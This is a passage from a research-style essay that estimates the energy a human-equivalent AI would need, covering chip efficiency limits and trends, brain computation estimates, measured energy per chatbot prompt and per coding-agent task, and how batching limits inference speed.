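DaemonicSigil, the remaining winner, worked out the time and energy needed to erase a bit, and concluded that the energy Cannell gave for a reliable bit was not a universal limit either. Cannell had restricted his claims to conventional machines that don't recover their energy, so this objection weakened his case less than the one about the cable. Gietelink Oldenziel became much more sceptical and now thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs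 sensible.

The brain's layout does save a great deal of energy compared with a GPU running a single copy of a brain-sized network, and this point does not depend on the tiles. Cannell calculated that the GPU would have to read 10^15 bits from memory at every step, which would take 300 kilowatts at 100 steps a second. Ho and colleagues' figure for the energy used in reading memory gives 500 kilowatts. A brain avoids these reads because its synapses both store the connection strengths and apply them, so only the neurons' signals have to travel. The claim that the brain is within a factor of ten of what physics allows is much less secure, because half or more of Cannell's minimum comes from the wires.

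### The room left in conventional chips

A few months after the contest, Erdil published an estimate of his own with Anson Ho and Tamay Besiroglu. They added up the two main costs of an operation, switching transistors and charging wires:

energy per operation = N × (Q + C × L × V²)

Here N is the number of transistors that switch, Q the energy of each switch, C the wire's capacitance per metre, L the length of wire per transistor, and V the voltage. They gave each quantity a range:

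| Quantity | Lowest plausible value | Highest plausible value |
|---|---|---|
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 J | 10^-18 J |
| Capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 F | 2 × 10^-10 F |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The range for the number of switches starts from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time. Real chips need many more transistors to control the arithmetic and support several number formats. The H100 has 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation in a clock cycle. Even if only a third of them are used for 16-bit operations, that is still about ten times as many as a bare 16-bit multiplier should need.

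If each quantity takes the middle value of its range on a logarithmic scale, transistors and wires use about the same amount of energy, and an ideal chip would do around 10^16 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew many random combinations from the ranges, which gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule. They assumed that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so the estimate falls to 2.9 × 10^14 at 16 bits, about 207 times as efficient as the H100. One standard deviation of uncertainty is a factor of five in either direction.

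This is somewhat more room for improvement than Cannell gave GPUs. But Cannell estimated the minimum energy a machine would need to perform the same logic at the same speed, while Ho and colleagues also allowed for fewer transistors per operation and lower voltage. Both estimates excluded reversible computing, which tries to recover the energy that ordinary circuits lose.

### What each generation has gained

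Chip makers' ratings have improved quickly, but part of the gain comes from doing arithmetic on shorter numbers. The figures below are in trillions of operations per joule for the chip alone, at its rated speed and power. The P100 and A100 figures come from *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), the V100 figure from *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025), and the H100 figure from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Rubin's speeds are from NVIDIA, and its range reflects the two standard power settings that Chu and colleagues describe, 1,800 and 2,300 watts. The top of that range is slightly too high because the chip runs somewhat slower at 1,800 watts.

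| Chip | Year | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 0.07 | | |
| V100 | 2017 | 0.36 | | |
| A100 | 2020 | 0.78 | | |
| H100 | 2022 | 1.4 | 2.8 | |
| GB200 | 2024 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 1.7–2.2 | 7.6–9.7 | 15–19 |

The biggest jump, a factor of five between 2016 and 2017, came from Tensor Cores, units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. From the H100 to Rubin, the best available rating rose five- to sevenfold. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers accounts for a factor of two, and the remaining factor of 2.7 to 3.5, or 28% to 36% a year, is improvement at the same precision.

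At 16 bits, Rubin is no better than the GB200 within the uncertainty of its power rating. Comparing whole sites gave almost a factor of two, but that comparison combined overhead figures from different sources. The lack of progress at 16 bits is largely due to a design decision. Chu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA doubled the width of the Tensor Cores only for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers because it expects most AI work to move to those formats. Engineers can therefore still achieve more than the 16-bit column suggests, but less than a comparison of each chip's best rating suggests.

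Long-run trends also depend on the choice of precision. According to *To Store or To Regenerate?*, energy per operation fell by about 31% a year at 16 bits and by 42% at each chip's lowest precision. Operations per joule therefore grew by 45% and 72% a year, and shorter numbers contributed about a third of the 72% growth on a logarithmic scale. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found a faster 16-bit trend of 55% a year for the top chips from 2007 to 2025. They used 32-bit speeds for chips released before 2016, which had no 16-bit hardware, so their trend also includes one change of precision.

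Memory has improved much more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed at which top chips fetch data grew by 19% a year when measured per watt, and by less than 6% a year when measured per dollar. Rubin fits this pattern. It fetches 19.2 trillion bytes a second, 2.4 times as many as the GB200, but only 1.25 to 1.6 times as many per watt. Workloads that spend most of their time waiting for memory gain less from a new chip than its arithmetic rating suggests.

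*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that the peak performance per watt of Google's chips has also risen steadily over five generations. It notes that designers now value performance per watt above performance per dollar of total cost, because electricity for new data centres is hard to secure.

### Has progress already ended?

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Tim Dettmers argues that hardware has nearly reached its limits. Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI and Carnegie Mellon University, had worked for years on running neural networks with low-precision numbers. He claims that GPU performance per cost stopped improving around 2018. Since then, in his view, makers have relied on features they can add only once, such as Tensor Cores, faster memory, and 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. He thinks 4 bits is about as low as numbers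 can usefully go, since any further change would trade accuracy or memory against speed.

Data movement is central to his case. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but information still has to travel to where the chip uses it, so memory takes up a growing part of the silicon. He added that steady improvement in AI requires exponentially growing computation. Rapidly improving GPUs used to make this growth possible, and without them costs must grow exponentially. He therefore concluded that scaling had one or perhaps two years left. He expected improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

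Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that developers waste most of their existing hardware's capacity. Leading training runs reach only about 20% of the chips' rated speed, and inference often stays below 10%. He added that existing models were trained on older chips, so they did not yet show the effect of the newest clusters. The two men debated their essays in January on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

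A year later, Dettmers's account of where the gains came from looks more accurate than his forecast. Rubin has no number format below 4 bits. Its highest advertised speed, 50,000 trillion operations a second, depends on skipping zeros in the data, and Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt this will work well. The slow progress in memory also supports his account. But Rubin roughly doubled the GB200's efficiency at the same 8-bit and 4-bit precision, a meaningful improvement, and AI systems have kept improving rapidly through 2026. His two-year forecast about scaling runs until the end of 2027, so it could still come true.

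Fu was right about the waste, as DeepSeek-V3's training on GB200s reached 21% of their rated speed, almost exactly his figure. Better software could in principle raise the useful work per joule several times, but this gain is limited too, since training that runs at 20% of a chip's rated speed can improve at most fivefold. Inference has more spare capacity, although memory speed makes much of it hard to use.

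Neither essay settles whether AGI is possible. Even if chip efficiency stopped improving, that would rule out AGI only if it needed more computation than builders could afford with existing chips. GPU trends can't show how much computation AGI needs.

### Other kinds of hardware

Ho and colleagues' ceiling doesn't apply to analog circuits, chips that compute inside their memory, or reversible logic. In-memory chips, like synapses, avoid using energy to fetch data. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* lists a 2019 research chip that did 30 trillion 6-bit operations per joule, nearly 40 times the A100's 16-bit figure. Rubin, the best GPU now on sale, runs 6-bit numbers at the same speed as 8-bit ones, so the 2019 chip is still three to four times as efficient. But it drew only about 1 watt and ran small image-recognition networks. A language model with hundreds of billions of parameters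 wouldn't fit on such a chip, and spreading it over many chips would bring back some of the energy use from moving data. A 2018 research chip in the same list reached 250 trillion operations per joule, but on single bits.

Analog circuits represent numbers by amounts of charge or current, so they can multiply at low precision using very little energy. Each extra bit of precision quadruples that energy, because halving the random variation takes four times as many electrons. A digital multiplier's energy grows only with the square of the number of bits. Cannell estimated that digital circuits start to use less energy than analog ones at around 8 bits. The move to 4-bit arithmetic makes analog designs more attractive than they were when neural networks needed 16 bits, but it also reduces the energy digital chips use.

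Of these approaches, only reversible computing could go below the Landauer limit. Takahashi and Hayashi give a simple example, an operation that flips one bit if another bit is 1 and otherwise leaves it alone. Doing it twice restores the original values, so it erases nothing, and a slow enough circuit could carry it out with almost no heat. The machine still has to store its results. If it writes them to blank memory, someone has to prepare that memory, and clearing used memory releases the heat that the operation saved. A reversible computer can reduce this heat by running its intermediate steps backwards, though this takes extra operations. Ho and colleagues describe such methods as very hard to implement in digital chips, and no AI accelerator on the market works this way.

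Light could replace some electrical wires. It loses little energy over long distances, and NVIDIA's newest network switch already has optical components in the same package as its chips. But Cannell thought light was impractical within a chip, because its wavelength is about a thousand times the size of the smallest electronic parts.

### How much improvement is left

At 8 bits, Ho and colleagues' estimate corresponds to about 1.2 × 10^15 operations per joule, which is 120 to 155 times Rubin's rating. At 4 bits, it is 240 to 310 times Rubin's rating. The gap is larger at 4 bits because using shorter numbers saves less energy on real chips than it could in theory.

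Smaller transistors alone won't get chips there soon. The industry's 2022 roadmap, which Ho and colleagues used for the cautious end of their ranges, projects that the spacing between transistors will shrink from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037 and the voltage will fall to 0.6 volts. These changes would cut the energy used by the wires by only about 40%. Most of the improvement would have to come from simpler circuits, moving data shorter distances and much lower voltages. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, which examined 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, forecast that GPUs would stop getting faster between 2027 and 2035 as transistors cease to shrink, with 32-bit arithmetic reaching at most 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second. Rubin's ordinary 32-bit units reach 1.3 × 10^14, but its Tensor Cores already do 2 × 10^15 with a shortened 32-bit format, so specialised circuits have exceeded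 a forecast based on transistor size and the number of cores.

If 8-bit efficiency keeps improving at the pace of the past four years, chips will gain the remaining factor of 120 to 155 in about 15 to 20 years. At the faster pace of 40% a year that Epoch AI found for chips up to 2024, they would take about 15 years. Uncertainty in the ceiling widens the second estimate to between 10 and 20 years.

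## How much power a human-equivalent AI needs

A hundredfold improvement in chip efficiency would matter enormously to an AI that drew a gigawatt and hardly at all to one that drew a kilowatt. Published estimates for a human-equivalent AI include both figures, and they all come down to one division:

power in watts = FLOP/s needed for one person's work ÷ FLOP delivered per joule

Engineers know the delivered efficiency of AI chips fairly well. It ranges from 0.36 trillion FLOP per joule for GB200s in training to 7 trillion for Rubins at their rated speed, a factor of 20. Inference that leaves chips idle while data arrives from memory might widen that range by another factor of 10. Estimates of the computation a person's work takes range from 10^13 to 10^21 FLOP/s, a factor of 100 million, so they account for nearly all the disagreement about power. The conversions below assume Rubins at a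 fifth of their rated speed, which deliver 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule.

### Estimates based on the brain

In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the storage and processing capability of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of humanity's total power use. He estimated that the brain uses 10 watts, which made computers a trillion times less efficient. He thought their efficiency doubled every three years, so catching up would take 40 doublings, or 120 years.

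Krauss didn't state how much computation he had assumed. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, worked it out from the average energy that the world's computers used per operation, about 25 billionths of a joule. At that rate, 10 terawatts could power 4 × 10^20 operations a second, more than most published estimates for the brain. The average included many old and inefficient processors. NVIDIA's Titan X, a GPU of the time, used 0.04 billionths of a joule per operation by Sandberg's figures, so Krauss's computer would have needed only 16 gigawatts with that chip. With Rubin GPUs it would need about 290 megawatts. That closes four and a half of Krauss's twelve orders of magnitude in eleven years, though more than half of the gain comes from choosing GPUs over the average processor, and some of the rest comes from using lower-precision numbers.

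Sandberg remarked that anyone who calculates energy use from an assumed number of brain operations can get any answer they want. The estimates he collected include 10^13 to 10^16 operations a second, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle derived in 1989 from the energy of nerve signals, and 10^22 to 10^25, which Sandberg himself had once used as a cautious estimate.

Joe Carlsmith made a more careful estimate in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know when AI would match people at various tasks. He consulted more than 30 experts and mainly worked by counting the signals between neurons. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thought an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. Multiplying synapses by firing rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals each second. A simple model of what one signal does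 to the receiving neuron takes about one FLOP, and he allowed up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated, which gives a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

This count leaves out other kinds of signalling, such as slower chemical signals and signals from cells that aren't neurons. Carlsmith left them out because most are slower, less precise or rarer than ordinary nerve signals, so they would add little to the count even if they matter. Chirimuuta's argument about the chemistry of living cells is an objection to leaving them out.

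Carlsmith also tried scaling up from artificial networks that do part of the brain's work. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories needs about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten images a second that people can recognise. He assumed that this is 1% of what the visual cortex does, that the visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, and that human-level recognition would take 100 times as much computation. These assumptions give 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He called the percentages "very made-up". Networks that imitate the retina gave him a higher range, 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, which he took as weak evidence that his signal count was too low.

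### A gigawatt for each AGI

The best-known pessimistic estimate comes from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and estimated a 0.4% chance of it by 2043. To get this figure, they multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, each assuming that the earlier steps succeed. For example, they gave 60% to someone inventing the algorithms, 60% to cheap and capable robots, and 70% to avoiding a war that derails progress. They gave the lowest probability, 16%, to running the equivalent of one person for less than $25 an hour.

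That 16% depends on their estimate that a brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so matching the upper figure takes a million of them. The chips alone draw 700 megawatts, and servers and cooling bring the total to a gigawatt or more. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt costs $100,000 an hour. Renting a million chips at the $20,000 a year each that Cannell gave for data-centre GPUs would cost $2.3 million an hour, about 90,000 times the $25 target. That ratio is close to the five orders of magnitude that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders saw between brains and current hardware.

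They expected hardware to improve by at most about two orders of magnitude in 15 years, which would leave a gap of three. AGI would then be affordable only if it needed about a thousandth of the computation they attributed to the brain. They thought this quite possible, since they put only an 80% probability on AGI's needs being within four orders of magnitude of the brain's in either direction. A bell curve with that spread has 17% of its probability at least three orders of magnitude below the centre, close to their 16%.

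If the centre of the same curve moves down to Carlsmith's 10^15, the chance of reaching $25 an hour rises to between 74% and 83%. The overall forecast would still be only about 2%, because it also depends on the other nine probabilities. One of those, the 46% chance that industry can build enough chips and power plants, should also rise if each AGI needs less computation.

The two estimates differ mainly in how much computation they attribute to each neuron. For 10^11 neurons, 10^21 FLOP/s is 10 billion FLOP/s per neuron, compared with 10,000 at Carlsmith's central figure. Carlsmith knew of one way to get the higher number. Researchers had trained a deep network to predict one neuron's behaviour in detail, and using such a network for every neuron could require about 10^21 FLOP/s. But we can't infer from the network's size how much of the neuron's behaviour matters for thinking.

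### Why an AI could need less than a brain, or more

Even a perfect count of the brain's operations wouldn't determine how many an AI needs. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge when you know of only one other bridge across the river. You can count its bricks to learn how many are enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

Sandberg points out that adding up a thousand numbers takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds, because a person represents each number slowly and redundantly. An AI that works directly with high-level concepts might similarly skip most of the brain's nerve signals. Even simulations of single neurons can be done with much less computation. A standard model takes about 1,200 FLOP to simulate a millisecond of a neuron's activity, while a simplified one takes 13 and may capture the behaviour that matters.

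An AI could also need far more power than a brain uses. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s assumes software that may be very hard to write, and first versions of software tend to be inefficient. Digital chips may also be inefficient at some of what neurons do.

The Landauer limit doesn't set a maximum for AI either. At body temperature, erasing a bit releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Sandberg's figure is about twice as high because he used too low a value for the limit. The limit caps what the brain can do, but a wasteful AI could perform more operations for the same result. The cap is also very loose. In one simple model of neurons that Sandberg cites, each nerve signal discards about one bit. At one signal per neuron per second, the brain would erase 10^11 bits a second, which would take less than a billionth of a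 watt at the Landauer limit.

### When electricity alone costs as much as a worker

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an AI that works at human speed uses $25 of electricity an hour if it draws 250 kilowatts, which is 12,500 times the power of a brain. The table compares the estimates with this break-even point. "Signal count" refers to Carlsmith's main method, and "2023 forecast" refers to the brain estimate behind the 0.4% figure.

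| Case | FLOP/s | Power | Times a brain's power | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal count, low | 10^13 | 7 W | 0.4 | under 0.1 cents |
| Signal count, central | 10^15 | 0.7 kW | 36 | 7 cents |
| Byrnes's server | 2.8 × 10^16 | 20 kW | 1,000 | $2 |
| Signal count, high | 10^17 | 71 kW | 3,600 | $7 |
| Break-even | 3.5 × 10^17 | 250 kW | 12,500 | $25 |
| 2023 forecast, low | 10^20 | 71 MW | 3.6 million | $7,100 |
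| Krauss's computer | 4 × 10^20 | 290 MW | 14 million | $29,000 |
| 2023 forecast, high | 10^21 | 710 MW | 36 million | $71,000 |

Carlsmith's whole range falls below the break-even point, and the server that Byrnes thought nobody would mind paying for is at one-twelfth of it. Better chips wouldn't be enough to meet the high estimates. Even if accelerators gained the whole factor of 120 to 155 in efficiency that seems to remain in conventional designs, 250 kilowatts would support about 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, only half of the 2023 forecast's lower figure.

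The 250-kilowatt limit is too high, however, because it leaves out the cost of hardware. That much power would run 100 Rubins, but even at Cannell's $20,000 a year per chip, $25 an hour would pay for only about ten chips and their electricity. That lowers the limit to 25 kilowatts, or 1,250 times a brain's power, which is not far above the power of Byrnes's server.

### Measured energy per prompt

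When Krauss and Cannell wrote, there were no AI workers whose electricity use anyone could estimate. Companies now publish some electricity figures for their chatbots, and researchers have begun using logs to estimate how much agents use.

Much of the disagreement about how much energy chatbots use comes from counting different things. Google measured 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini app when it included servers, idle machines and cooling, but 0.10 when it counted only the active accelerators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave 0.34 for an average ChatGPT query without explaining how the company had calculated it. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to cover the server and the building's overhead but not idle machines. After the adjustment, five estimates for ordinary production chatbots agreed within a factor of 1.8.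 *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* gives a median of 0.31 watt-hours for large models and attributes some much higher published figures to unrealistic assumptions about how companies run the models.

The table gives Bahi's typical values and ranges, with the time for which the same energy would run a 20-watt brain.

| Task | Watt-hours | Range | Brain time |
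|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 1 minute |
| Answer with reasoning | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 14 minutes |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 7.5 hours |
| One session with a coding agent | 321 | 41–1,200 | 16 hours |
| A developer's use of coding agents in a day | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 4.5 days |

In an essay republished by Skeptical Science as *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather said the small energy figures for chat seemed inconsistent with AI's huge total energy use. Agents help explain the difference, since one delegated task uses as much energy as 440 chat answers. But the figures for agents are also the least reliable. They come from the logs of two people, Hausfather and the programmer Simon Couch, who multiplied their token counts by assumed amounts of energy per token.

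### Why agents use so much

An agent uses most of its energy to process input, because it calls the model again after every step and each call includes everything that has happened so far. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) examined eight models as they repaired real software and found that agents used far more tokens than conversations about code did, mainly because of this input. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data from GitHub's Copilot coding agent, where the median request contains 68,000 tokens of input and produces 247 tokens of output. An ordinary chat has around 1,000 tokens of input and 100 of output.

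Operators cache the model's intermediate results, so the chip doesn't have to repeat the arithmetic for about 63,000 of the 68,000 input tokens. It still has to fetch the cached results from memory, and no provider discloses how much energy that takes.

Couch estimates that each output token takes 7 joules, each new input token 1.4 and each cached input token 0.14 (1,950, 390 and 39 watt-hours per million tokens). The median Copilot request would use 4.9 watt-hours, with output accounting for only a tenth. Couch derived these numbers from Epoch AI's estimate for a typical query and the ratios between Anthropic's token prices, assuming that prices follow energy use. Other estimates differ considerably. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites 33.8 watt-hours for a GPT-5 prompt with 10,000 tokens of input, 1,500 of output and a high reasoning setting, whereas Couch's numbers give 7 watt-hours for the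 same token counts. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026) uses about half of Couch's figure for output.

The token counts also allow a rough comparison with the brain. The leading developers don't publish their models' sizes, but suppose an agent's model uses 200 billion parameters for each token, nine times as many as Qwen3-235B-A22B. At two operations per parameter, the 5,250 uncached tokens in a Copilot request need 2 × 10^15 FLOP, leaving out some extra arithmetic for long inputs. If the request takes five seconds, the agent runs at about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. That is within a factor of three of Carlsmith's central figure and a factor of 250,000 below the 2023 forecast's lower figure. The agreement with Carlsmith may be a coincidence, but the estimate shows that a machine can do much skilled work with far less than 10^20 FLOP/s.

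The agent uses more energy than this calculation suggests. At 4.9 watt-hours per request, it performs only about 0.12 trillion FLOP per joule, a twelfth of the figure used in the table of brain estimates. Either Couch's estimates are too high or chips spend much of their energy on something other than arithmetic. The second explanation is plausible because fetching cached results also takes energy.

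### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the software tasks it can complete, based on how long they take skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a rise from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours (uncertainty range 5 to 66 hours) for Claude Opus 4.6. By November, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

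These numbers are probably somewhat too high. Human completion times vary a lot, and METR (2026) suggested in March that correcting for this could lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. Even a 60% reduction would leave a 27-hour horizon at nearly 11 hours. So the best models should complete more than half of the checkable software tasks that take a skilled person an eight-hour day.

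### The energy of a day's work

One can estimate the energy such a task needs from the energy used per call to the model. A typical Copilot request takes about 5 watt-hours, but longer projects need more per call. *WFDB-x* (2026) describes a project in which agents rewrote WFDB, a software package for medical signals such as heart recordings, in seven programming languages between 15 and 29 October 2026. The agents read 4.73 billion tokens, mostly from the cache, with an average of 254,000 per call. The work would have cost about $1,740 at list prices, and the costs imply about 10 million tokens of output and 125 million of newly cached input. Using Couch's energy factors, the project took about 250 kilowatt-hours, or 13 watt-hours for each of some 18,600 calls. Its average power over the two weeks was about 700 watts.

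If a day-long task takes between 200 and 2,000 calls at 5 to 13 watt-hours each, it uses between 1 and 26 kilowatt-hours. The number of calls is a guess, but the result fits the other evidence. Bahi's 2.15 kilowatt-hours for a developer's daily use falls in the lower part of the range. In *ChemE-as-Code*, agents worked on the design of an ammonia plant over 63 sessions and used an estimated 6 to 116 kilowatt-hours in total, or 0.1 to 1.8 per session. The upper figure assumes that a cached token takes as much energy as a new one, and the lower figure assumes that it takes almost none. Hausfather assumed that a cached token takes between 1% and 25% of the energy of a new one, which would put the WFDB project at about 90 to 520 kilowatt-hours.

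Heavier use is common at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, adds that agents completed 5.7 workdays per researcher each day, counting eight hours of continuous operation as a workday. That suggests about $420 per agent workday. If these agents use as much energy per dollar as those in the WFDB project, one workday takes 60 kilowatt-hours, an average of 7.5 kilowatts. This estimate is very rough, since OpenAI's prices and models differ from that project's and an agent may do much more or much less in eight hours than a person.

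The plausible range for a day's work is therefore about 1 to 60 kilowatt-hours. Over eight hours, that averages 125 watts to 7.5 kilowatts, which includes Cannell's 1 kilowatt per agent and is well below Byrnes's 20 kilowatts. The break-even point for an eight-hour day is 2,000 kilowatt-hours.

### What the estimates leave out

Failed attempts add to the energy used per success, and agents fail more often in ordinary work than on METR's tests. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from this and similar data from Google that benchmarks greatly exaggerate how long a real task AI can handle. If each attempt at a four-to-eight-hour task had an independent 35% chance of success, an agent would need nearly three attempts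 on average. But real failures aren't independent. An agent that misunderstands an unfamiliar codebase may misunderstand it on every attempt, and then using more electricity to retry won't complete the task.

Someone also has to check whether the agent failed. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. Half an hour of checking at $25 an hour costs $12.50, the price of 125 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which is more than the task itself uses in any of the estimates above. Developers could use extra computation to reduce this cost, for instance by having several agents check one another's work.

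Training also uses energy, and the amount per task depends on how much people use the model. If a final run of 78 million kilowatt-hours is a quarter of all the computation that goes into a model, the total is about 310 million kilowatt-hours. That adds about 3 kilowatt-hours per task if the model does 100 million day-long tasks, but only 0.03 if it does ten billion. Some tasks would take less than 3 kilowatt-hours to run. Idle machines add a little more, and made up 10% of Google's figure for the energy used by a chat prompt.

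A completed day's work would take roughly 6 to 200 kilowatt-hours, counting three attempts per success, a share of training and 10% for idle machines. The electricity would cost 60 cents to $20, compared with $200 for eight hours of human work at $25 an hour. Efficiency is also improving quickly, at least for chat, where Google cut the energy used by its median prompt by a factor of 33 in a year.

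All of this concerns software and research tasks, and an AI that could do only those would not be human-equivalent. Models remain weaker where success is hard to check. In one of METR's tests, models designed new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody knows how much computation better judgment would take, or whether more computation would supply it. The electricity would cost as much as the worker if better judgment took ten times as much energy as the highest estimate here, or 300 times as much as the lowest.

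## What adding more chips can and cannot buy

Premise 2 of the compensation argument is that if better judgment takes more computation, developers can supply it by buying more chips. Extra chips improve some things more than others. Developers can use them to run a larger model, run more copies of the same model, make one copy think faster, or finish a training run sooner. The number of copies grows roughly in proportion to the number of chips, but the speed of a single copy soon stops increasing.

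### Reading the model at every step

A language model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For each token, the chips must run every layer of the model. A large model's parameters don't fit in the small memory next to the arithmetic units, so the chips fetch them from a larger memory again for every token. The larger memory's capacity limits how big the model can be, and its bandwidth, the amount of data it delivers per second, limits how fast the chips can run it.

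Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with 1 trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 GB200s. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The rack's memory holds 13.4 terabytes and delivers 576 terabytes a second, so one pass through the model takes 0.87 milliseconds. A single user could therefore get at most about 1,150 tokens a second, and the arithmetic units would be idle nearly all the time.

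Operators therefore serve many users in a batch. Suppose each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. Reading the model 1,000 times takes 870 milliseconds, however many users share it. Each user adds 0.5 milliseconds for reading that user's cache of intermediate results, and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. The chips can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower activity sets the pace:

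time in milliseconds = the larger of (870 + 0.5 × users) and (1.5 × users)

| Users in the batch | Time for 1,000 tokens each | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, whole rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 1.3 s | 770 | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 3.0 s | 330 | 667,000 |

Going from 1 user to 870 multiplies the rack's output by 580 and slows each user by only a third. Beyond 870, the arithmetic units are fully used, so extra users slow everyone down without increasing output.

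This gives large services a big advantage. According to *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, someone who ran a large model alone at a reasonable speed might pay a thousand times as much as a customer of a shared service. A service needs about 1,000 simultaneous users to keep its chips reasonably busy. If each customer is online for ten minutes a day, it needs at least 144,000 customers in total.

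Batching helps agents less because their long texts need large caches, and users can share the model's parameters but not their caches. With 25,000 tokens of input, the arithmetic units are fully busy at 130 users instead of 870. With 128,000 tokens, each cache takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, so reading 110 of them takes as long as reading the whole model. Epoch AI estimated that all the GB200s and newer GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could write 20 billion tokens a second for users with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million for users with 128,000. At 35 tokens a second each, that lower rate is enough for about 14 million agents.

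### A thousand copies at brain speed

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell had applied the same reasoning to a brain-sized model. He estimated that one GPU from 2021 could do a brain's arithmetic in real time but had less than a thousandth of the memory the model needed. A developer would have to buy about 1,000 GPUs just to store the model, and a single copy would use only a thousandth of their arithmetic capacity. To use the rest, the developer would have to run 1,000 copies that share each reading of the parameters, which would cost little more than running one.

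The number of GPUs has fallen only a little since then. Cannell's brain-sized model takes up 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 670 GPUs in nine GB200 racks. One pass through the model would take 23 milliseconds, which allows 43 steps a second rather than the 100 Cannell assumed. Adding racks increases memory capacity and bandwidth together, so more chips can run a proportionally bigger model at the same speed, as long as the links between them are fast enough.

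A commenter asked Cannell why 300 GPUs couldn't run one AI at 300 times human speed. He replied that GPUs reach their rated speed only when they can use each number about a thousand times after fetching it, which isn't possible with a single mind thinking one thought after another. It is possible when they process many patches of an image, many copies of a mind, or many positions in a text together.

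Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, process all the tokens of an input together, so they read much faster than they write. In Epoch AI's example, the rack reads 8,000 tokens in about 1 millisecond, while a copy of the model serving a single user takes 870 milliseconds to write 1,000, which is about 7,000 times as long per token. Adding chips makes an AI read faster, but the AI still has to finish each sentence before it can write the next.

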